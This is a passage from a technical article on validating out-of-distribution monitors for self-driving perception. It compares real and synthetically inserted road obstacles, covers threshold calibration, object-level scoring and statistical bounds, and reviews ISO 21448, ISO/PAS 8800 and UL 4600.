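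RbA allows a fairly clean comparison because *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* lists its results both with and without outlier exposure. The extra training raised AP from 59.1% to 75.5% on the pasted objects in Static, and from 61.0% to 70.8% on the real objects in Lost and Found. This closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score on Static, but only 25% on Lost and Found. Without outlier exposure, RbA did slightly better on the real objects than on the pasted ones, even though the real objects are much rarer.

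The monitor in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* uses no outlier exposure and shows the same pattern more strongly, with an AP of 65.4% on Static and 75.0% on Lost and Found. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the monitor looks for gaps in the area that the segmenter labels as road, which suits Lost and Found better than Static, where objects appear all over the image.

If the traces of pasting mislead a monitor during training, more realistic insertions should make it better at detecting real objects. de Jorge and colleagues tested this by training monitors on objects from the same COCO classes, either pasted or inpainted. The table shows AP on real objects.

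| Monitor and real test set | No outlier exposure | Pasted objects | Inpainted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL, Lost and Found | 1.6% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| RPL, RoadObstacle21 | 45.2% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| RPL, RoadAnomaly21 | 53.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly, Lost and Found | 36.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly, RoadObstacle21 | 73.6% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly, RoadAnomaly21 | 93.0% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

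On Lost and Found, inpainting was clearly better than pasting for both monitors. On RoadAnomaly21 it was worse for both, and Mask2Anomaly scored slightly lower with it than without any outlier exposure. The FPR95 values on RoadAnomaly21 are more worrying, because RPL's fell from 39.6% without outlier exposure to 18.1% with pasted objects but rose to 46.8% with inpainted ones.

de Jorge and colleagues suggest that the strong domain shift in RoadAnomaly21 limits the benefit of realistic training images. That fits the gains on Lost and Found, whose streets are the most like Cityscapes, but it doesn't explain why RPL got worse than it was with pasted objects. Chance may also play a part. Only ten images of this kind have public labels, and if the scores come from those, one or two difficult pictures could shift them by several points.

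Loiseau and colleagues also found no advantage for inpainting on RoadAnomaly21. When they trained RbA, its AP rose from 78.4% to 85.3% with pasted COCO objects, to 84.9% with hand-picked inpainted objects, and to 84.8% with all their inpainted images, including the faulty ones. So realism seems to matter less for training than for testing. A monitor learns a good deal about real objects from crude pasted ones, even if it also learns to recognise pasting.

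Using the same insertion method for training and testing can mislead a tester. On the Cityscapes images that de Jorge and colleagues inpainted for testing, RPL scored 94.3% after training on inpainted objects and 88.4% after training on pasted ones. A developer relying on that test would choose the version trained on inpainted objects, which is better on Lost and Found but 10 points worse on RoadAnomaly21. It is safer to test with objects inserted by a different method from the one used in training, and to check the choice on more than one dataset of real objects.

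### Real and inserted objects in the BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest whose test images include both real and inserted objects. The real objects come from SegmentMeIfYouCan, and the inserted ones come from the 656 hand-picked images from Loiseau and colleagues. Vu and colleagues count 26 kinds of object in those 656 images, so the selection apparently dropped some of the 42 kinds that the generator was asked to draw.

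One team's results include separate scores for the two subsets. The team tried seven models, six of them based on DINOv2.

| Model | Score on real objects | Score on inserted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Five DINOv2 models with a simple final layer | 87.9 to 90.4 | 74.0 to 76.7 |
| DINOv2 with a more complex decoder | 66.7 | 49.9 |
| Model with smaller-scale pretraining | 62.1 | 47.6 |

The lower scores on the edited images don't necessarily mean that inserted objects are harder to detect, because the two scores measure different things. According to Vu and colleagues, the contest measures only OOD detection on the real images. On the edited images, it also measures how accurately the model segments the ordinary street and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It combines these results through a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. A model could therefore detect real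 and inserted objects equally well, with 90 for OOD detection on both, but get only 2 × 90 × 65 / (90 + 65) ≈ 75.5 on the edited images if it had 65 for the rest.

Even that explanation doesn't fit the row for the DINOv2 model with the more complex decoder. Averaged over the two subsets, this model had the best OOD detection of all seven, with an AP of 84.1% and an AUROC of 98.8%. Results that good can't combine to a score of 66.7 on the real images, so the column may include something else. The scores therefore don't show which kind of object is harder.

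The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99 across all seven models, but only about 0.58 among the five similar DINOv2 models. This illustrates how much a wide range of model quality raises a correlation, although the 0.58 is very uncertain because it comes from only five models.

UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept both subsets and added a track for models trained only on synthetic data. Both editions forbid participants from expanding their training data with generative models, which makes the inserted objects a fairer test because nobody can prepare for them by training on the output of a similar generator. Publishing the same OOD measures separately for each subset would make the contest a much better comparison of real and inserted objects.

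### Comparing misses on matched images

A monitor can have the same miss rate on real and inserted objects but miss different kinds of objects in each set. For example, it might miss a box and a suitcase among the real objects, and a chair and a tyre among the inserted ones. Developers who relied on the synthetic test would then work on the wrong problems.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, therefore compare individual images. Let f be the perception model, x_s a synthetic image, and R the set of all real images that fit the same description of the scene. The synthetic image is faithful in its output if R contains at least one real image x for which

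D(f(x_s), f(x)) ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between two outputs and ε is the largest difference the tester accepts. Similar pixels don't guarantee this, since a small change in an image can alter a model's output.

Cheng and colleagues also define a safety-aware version, in which the two outputs have to agree only about objects that matter for safety. If the model misses a nearby car in both images, the synthetic image counts as faithful because it reproduces a dangerous mistake. It also counts as faithful if the two outputs differ only on a car too far away to matter.

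To test this, they took 90 photographs from KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, and made three synthetic versions of each. One has the look of the CARLA simulator, and ControlNet generated the other two, one from the photograph's outlines and one from a depth map. They ran three object detectors on all the images and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in a photograph or its synthetic version but not in both. Instead of doing a proper safety analysis, they treated every object above a certain size as relevant. The table shows the number of disagreements after they adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to minimize it.

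| Detector | CARLA look | Redrawn from outlines | Redrawn from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

For SSD300, the images redrawn from outlines were almost as faithful as those with the CARLA look, but for the other two detectors they caused more than twice as many disagreements. An insertion method that works well for one monitor may therefore work badly for another, so someone else's validation isn't enough reason for a tester to adopt a method.

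The adjustments helped only moderately. For SSD300 on the images with the CARLA look, disagreements fell from 130 with the worst settings to 105 with the best, but for FCOS on the images redrawn from depth, they fell only from 240 to 230. Cheng and colleagues chose the best settings using the same 90 pairs on which they measured the improvement, so some of it may be luck. They plan to use separate images in future work.

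Their study involved neither unfamiliar objects nor a monitor, but the method is easy to adapt. On a closed road, the tester photographs the empty scene with a fixed camera, puts down a real cardboard box and takes a second photograph. The tester then inserts a box at the same place and size in the photograph of the empty road. The camera, the road and very nearly the light are the same in both pictures. In an invented example with 40 such pairs, the monitor responds like this:

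| | Alarm on inserted box | No alarm on inserted box |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm on real box** | 28 | 2 |
| **No alarm on real box** | 8 | 2 |

The monitor catches 36 of the 40 inserted boxes (90%) but only 30 of the real ones (75%). More importantly, testing with inserted boxes reveals only two of the ten real boxes that the monitor misses. In the other eight pairs, only the inserted box set off the alarm, and comparing the two images may show why. If the inserted boxes have sharper edges than the real ones, the editing is the likely cause. If the real boxes are darker or flatter, the generator probably drew an easier object. Pasting in a cut-out photograph of the real box would show which explanation is right.

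## Setting the alarm threshold and stating what the test supports

In the invented test with 40 pairs of boxes, the monitor either raised an alarm or did not, so somebody had already chosen its threshold. The developer of a real vehicle chooses the threshold before the car encounters any unfamiliar object. The tester should likewise set the threshold on ordinary street images and record it before scoring the images with inserted objects.

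### Scores that choose the threshold from the answers

FPR95 reverses that order, because finding the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD pixels requires the masks. The 95% is an input to the calculation, so a developer can't infer from it what share of a new object's pixels the same threshold would catch.

Chan and colleagues also use the masks to set the threshold for their object counts. By default, they take the threshold with the highest F1, a score that combines precision P and recall R:

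F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the invented image with 20 sofa pixels, F1 is 38% at the higher threshold and 20% at the lower one, so this rule picks the higher. A threshold fixed in advance can at best match the F1 this rule gets on the same images, and will usually score lower.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) adds that researchers usually score each OOD set separately, which gives the monitor a different threshold for each set. Suppose 95% of sofa pixels score above 0.6, but the threshold must drop to 0.4 to catch 95% of flattened cardboard pixels. If 1% of normal pixels exceed 0.6 and 6% exceed 0.4, the monitor has an FPR95 of 1% on sofas and 6% on cardboard. A car can use only one of these thresholds. At 0.6 it may miss much of the cardboard, and at 0.4 its false positive rate is six times the rate reported for sofas.

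A monitor can rank unfamiliar inputs correctly and still fail at a fixed threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for agents trained by trial and error, reports that some detectors separated normal from abnormal scores at the same moment but had trouble crossing their preset threshold in time.

### Setting the threshold on normal images

A simple method is to collect normal images that played no part in training, find the highest threshold at which each would still trigger an alarm, and put the monitor's threshold just above the highest of these values. None of the n images then sets off an alarm, but future ones may. The chance that the true false alarm rate is still above p is

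(1 − p)ⁿ

With 150 normal images and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the chance that the threshold misses the target is 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 22%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) warns that 150 normal images can't guarantee a 1% false alarm rate with 95% confidence. That takes 299 images, and a target of 0.1% takes 2,995. Even then, about one calibration set in 20 will produce a threshold that misses the target.

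The calculation assumes that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. Mask2Anomaly gave normal pixels higher scores in darkness and bad weather, so a threshold set on images of sunny streets could cause constant alarms at night. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, which also relies on ranking calibration scores. It does not claim the method's usual guarantee, because calibration data and later data may differ.

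For a test with inserted objects, the calibration images should be unedited, since a deployed monitor receives unedited images. They should also come from different streets than the test images.

### From flagged pixels to alarms

LARAD has an FPR95 of 0.07% on RoadObstacle21, and *OoDDINO* reports 0.05% and 0.06% for two versions of its method. Even rates this low can matter if the false positives are clustered. In a Cityscapes image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, 0.07% is about 1,470 pixels. Together they would form a square 38 pixels wide, roughly the size a 0.6 m box would appear 35 m ahead, and the car might brake for it, whereas isolated pixels would disappear once the software discarded small patches.

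The average also doesn't show how false pixels are distributed over time. One frame in a hundred could contain 147,000 of them and the other 99 none. The average covers only the road, which fills about 39% of the picture in RoadObstacle21.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) describes typical steps for turning flagged pixels into objects. The software joins neighbouring flagged pixels into patches and drops those below a minimum area. Thin false patches often remain along kerbs and guardrails because the model that finds the road stops a few pixels short of the road's edge. Widening the road region removes them but may also remove small obstacles near the edge. A depth estimate then helps to remove patches that lie flush with the road surface, since real obstacles stick out from it, but this step could also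 remove a flat object such as a sheet of cardboard.

All these settings affect what the monitor misses, so the tester has to fix them along with the threshold. Chan and colleagues based their minimum patch sizes, 500 pixels for the general test and 50 for road obstacles, on the smallest labelled objects in the test sets, so these settings also depend on the test labels. A square patch of 500 pixels is about 22 pixels wide. With the Cityscapes camera, a 0.6 m box looks smaller than that beyond about 61 m, a distance a car at 100 km/h covers in 2.2 seconds.

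The false alarm rate also needs converting into alarms per hour. At 10 frames a second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 false alarms an hour. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured rates of 0.4% to 1% for a laser-based monitor in a simulator that ran at 10 steps a second. At those rates, the monitor would raise a false alarm on 144 to 360 steps in every hour of safe driving.

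A common remedy is to require an alarm in two frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 36 an hour to one every 28 hours. But a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later, so the actual reduction is smaller. The tester can measure that reduction only on continuous footage, counting each run of consecutive alarms once.

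### Scoring objects instead of pixels

A driver cares whether the monitor detected the box, regardless of how many of the box's pixels it flagged. To count objects, Chan and colleagues compare each labelled object with the flagged patches that touch it. The overlap score is the number of pixels the object and patches share, divided by the number covered by either. If one patch covers two neighbouring suitcases, the pixels on the second suitcase don't count against the first. An object counts as found if its score exceeds a limit, and a patch whose own score is at or below the limit counts as a false object.

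The table shows results on RoadObstacle21 with a limit of 25%. Its 327 images contain 388 labelled objects.

| Method | AP | Objects missed | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 15.7% | 255 | 1,673 |
| Road inpainting (redraws the road and looks for differences) | 55.8% | 29 | 5,453 |
| SynBoost (redraws the whole scene and adds uncertainty estimates) | 71.3% | 136 | 388 |
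| Maximised entropy (learns to be uncertain about COCO objects) | 85.1% | 136 | 202 |

AP alone does not show how many objects a method misses or how many false objects it produces. SynBoost and maximised entropy miss the same number of objects, although their AP differs by 14 percentage points. Road inpainting misses by far the fewest but produces almost 17 false objects per image.

These counts are stricter than an alarm requires. If a monitor flags only a tenth of a sofa, the sofa counts as missed and the flagged patch counts as a false object, even though that flag might well have been enough for the car to brake in time.

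*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabels three sets of real photographs so that every object counts separately. This raised the number of objects in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 to 739, partly because a flock of sheep had been labelled as a single region. The benchmark includes objects as small as 10 pixels. Its main score is also called average precision, but it works on whole objects. A prediction is correct if its overlap with an object reaches a set limit, and the score averages the results for limits from 50% to 95%.

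| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.4% | 32.2% |

On RoadObstacle21, Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 93.3% for pixels but scores only 17.2% for objects. It does worst on small objects, which on the road are often distant. A 0.6 m box covers fewer than 1,000 pixels when it is more than about 43 m away, and a car at 100 km/h travels that distance in about 1.5 seconds.

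The benchmark requires accurate outlines and requires the monitor to separate one sheep from another. An alarm needs neither, so the low scores don't mean that the monitor overlooks 99% of small objects. A simpler rule is enough for a monitor test, such as counting an object as found if the monitor flags at least a quarter of it while the car can still stop. The tester should choose the rule before the test and report the results by distance.

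### How many objects are enough

If the monitor misses none of n independent objects, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value p for which a run of n successes would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 objects with no misses, the bound p is about 1%, which can be quickly approximated as 3/n. One miss raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three misses to about 2.6%. The 3/n approximation also works for false alarms. Thirty hours of normal driving without a false alarm supports a claim of fewer than one every 10 hours.

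300 frames of one sofa aren't 300 independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, as in the filmed sequences in Lost and Found. In the worst case, the whole video is a single trial, and one success only shows that the miss rate is below 95%. Ten such successes, with different sofas in different streets, would lower the bound to 26%.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* gives the equivalent advice for factories, which is to count images from one batch or of one repeated specimen as a single unit. With inserted objects, it may be harder to see what the images share. A tester who inserts 300 objects into the same ten photographs has tested only ten backgrounds, and 300 sofas from one generator may all have the same style.

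The bound also applies only to objects and scenes chosen in the same way as those in the test. If the 300 objects include 12 of each of 25 kinds, the bound for any one kind, such as crocodiles, is 22%. The test gives no bound for kinds it didn't include.

### From detection rate to accident rate

A safety argument needs the rate of accidents, which also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. Coverage is the share of those situations in which the monitor prevents the accident. If the monitor causes no accidents itself, then

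accident rate ≤ hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

Suppose unfamiliar objects would put a car in danger once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor's coverage is 99%. The accident rate from this cause is then at most 1/10,000 × 0.01 per hour, or one in a million hours. Showing this directly would take about three million hours of driving without such an accident, or about 340 years for one car driving non-stop. Testing the monitor's coverage instead takes only 300 successful trials.

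The saving depends on assumptions that can't be checked with inserted objects, above all how often each kind of object turns up on real roads. Suppose the monitor catches every animal but only 90% of flat debris. A test with 90% animals and 10% debris gives 99% coverage. If the proportions on the road are reversed, coverage is 91% and the bound on the accident rate is nine times higher. The proportions have to come from fleet records, accident reports or road maintenance data, because neither the street photographs nor the image generator contains them. The hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours has to come from similar sources.

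The argument also depends on the assumption that an alarm on an inserted object means a prevented accident. Real objects may be harder to detect, and the correlations between scores on inserted and real objects don't show how much harder. The car must also have time to react, and only a closed-loop or track test can show whether it does.

Terrosi and colleagues show that even a correct measurement of coverage can become outdated. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at different stages. A separate monitor used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same drives with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

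| Easiest traffic setting | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Version 5 drove better on its own, but its remaining mistakes were harder for the monitor to correct, so the car with both was slightly less safe. An estimate of version 5's crash rate that used the coverage measured with version 2 would have been 39% too low, averaged over all four traffic settings.

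The simulated car crashed far too often to represent a real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur, without suggesting how common it is. Because it can occur, a tester can't multiply a new hazard rate by an old coverage figure without checking that the figure still holds. Guerin and colleagues likewise treat safety gain and availability cost as valid only for the model and operating conditions in which the tester measured them. After retraining, the tester therefore has to measure coverage again, even if the monitor and the inserted objects are unchanged.

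### What the safety standards say

According to *Trust Your Generator*, no known standard in 2024 prescribed a particular method for detecting out-of-model-scope errors. The main standards describe how to argue that a vehicle is safe, and the developer has to explain what a test contributes to that argument.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, separates known from unknown scenarios and has developers evaluate the remaining risk from each. Testers have to think of an object before they can insert it, so a test with a mattress, for example, mainly covers a known hazard. A long and varied list of objects can give some evidence about unknown hazards, but it is still limited to objects that someone thought to include.

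ISO 21448's examples of verification and validation include simulation, test tracks, long-term vehicle testing and the injection of conditions that might trigger hazardous behaviour. Inserting a synthetic object into an image fits the last of these well. The standard also calls for monitoring incidents once the vehicle is in use, which could supply the missing data on how often unfamiliar objects occur.

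An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example acceptance criterion. It also has an annex on defining an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. A tester can't compare AP with either kind of limit, which is another reason to report misses per object and false alarms per hour.

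ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to AI. It covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs a vehicle function, so it applies to a monitor trained on data. ISO explains that AI applications are too varied and change too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document gives principles for a safety argument specific to each project. It has sections on threshold design, virtual versus physical testing, and regularly re-evaluating the argument while vehicles are in operation.

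UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, takes a similar approach. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard's central requirement as a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A test with inserted objects could be part of that evidence. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient on its own for highly automated vehicles and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

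A tester should record which edition of a standard a safety argument refers to, because the ISO documents are now under revision. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in July it began work on a draft of the second edition of ISO 21448. It has also been preparing a new technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, since June. In October, ISO registered the first two parts of a full international standard on AI safety in road vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain general requirements, with more detailed ones for machine learning to follow in later parts. The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still the most recent.

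### A template for reporting a test

The right-hand column contains the entries for an invented test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor and monitored model | Version numbers; 19 Cityscapes classes; DINOv2 backbone; monitor trained on pasted COCO objects |
| Correct alarm | Main rule: any OOD object on the road. Second rule: any output that would make the car act unsafely |
| Objects and scenes | 300 objects of 25 kinds, each in a different street; dry roads in daylight; 10 to 60 m away |
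| Insertion | Inpainting, original background restored; 410 images generated, 110 rejected; two people checked every mask |
| Threshold | Set before the test on 3,000 unedited images from separate drives; patches under 50 pixels discarded |
| Misses | 3 of 300, all beyond 50 m; miss rate below 2.6% with 95% confidence |
| False alarms | None in 30 hours of normal driving; fewer than one per 10 hours with 95% confidence |
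| Controls | Alarm rates for inserted cars, real cars, re-edited empty road and 40 real boxes |
| Effect on the vehicle | Safety gain, availability cost and closed-loop results for this model version |
| Not tested | Night, rain, other kinds of object, and how often any of these objects occurs |
| Claim | On dry roads in daylight, this monitor flags at least 97% of inserted objects of these 25 kinds at 10 to 60 m |
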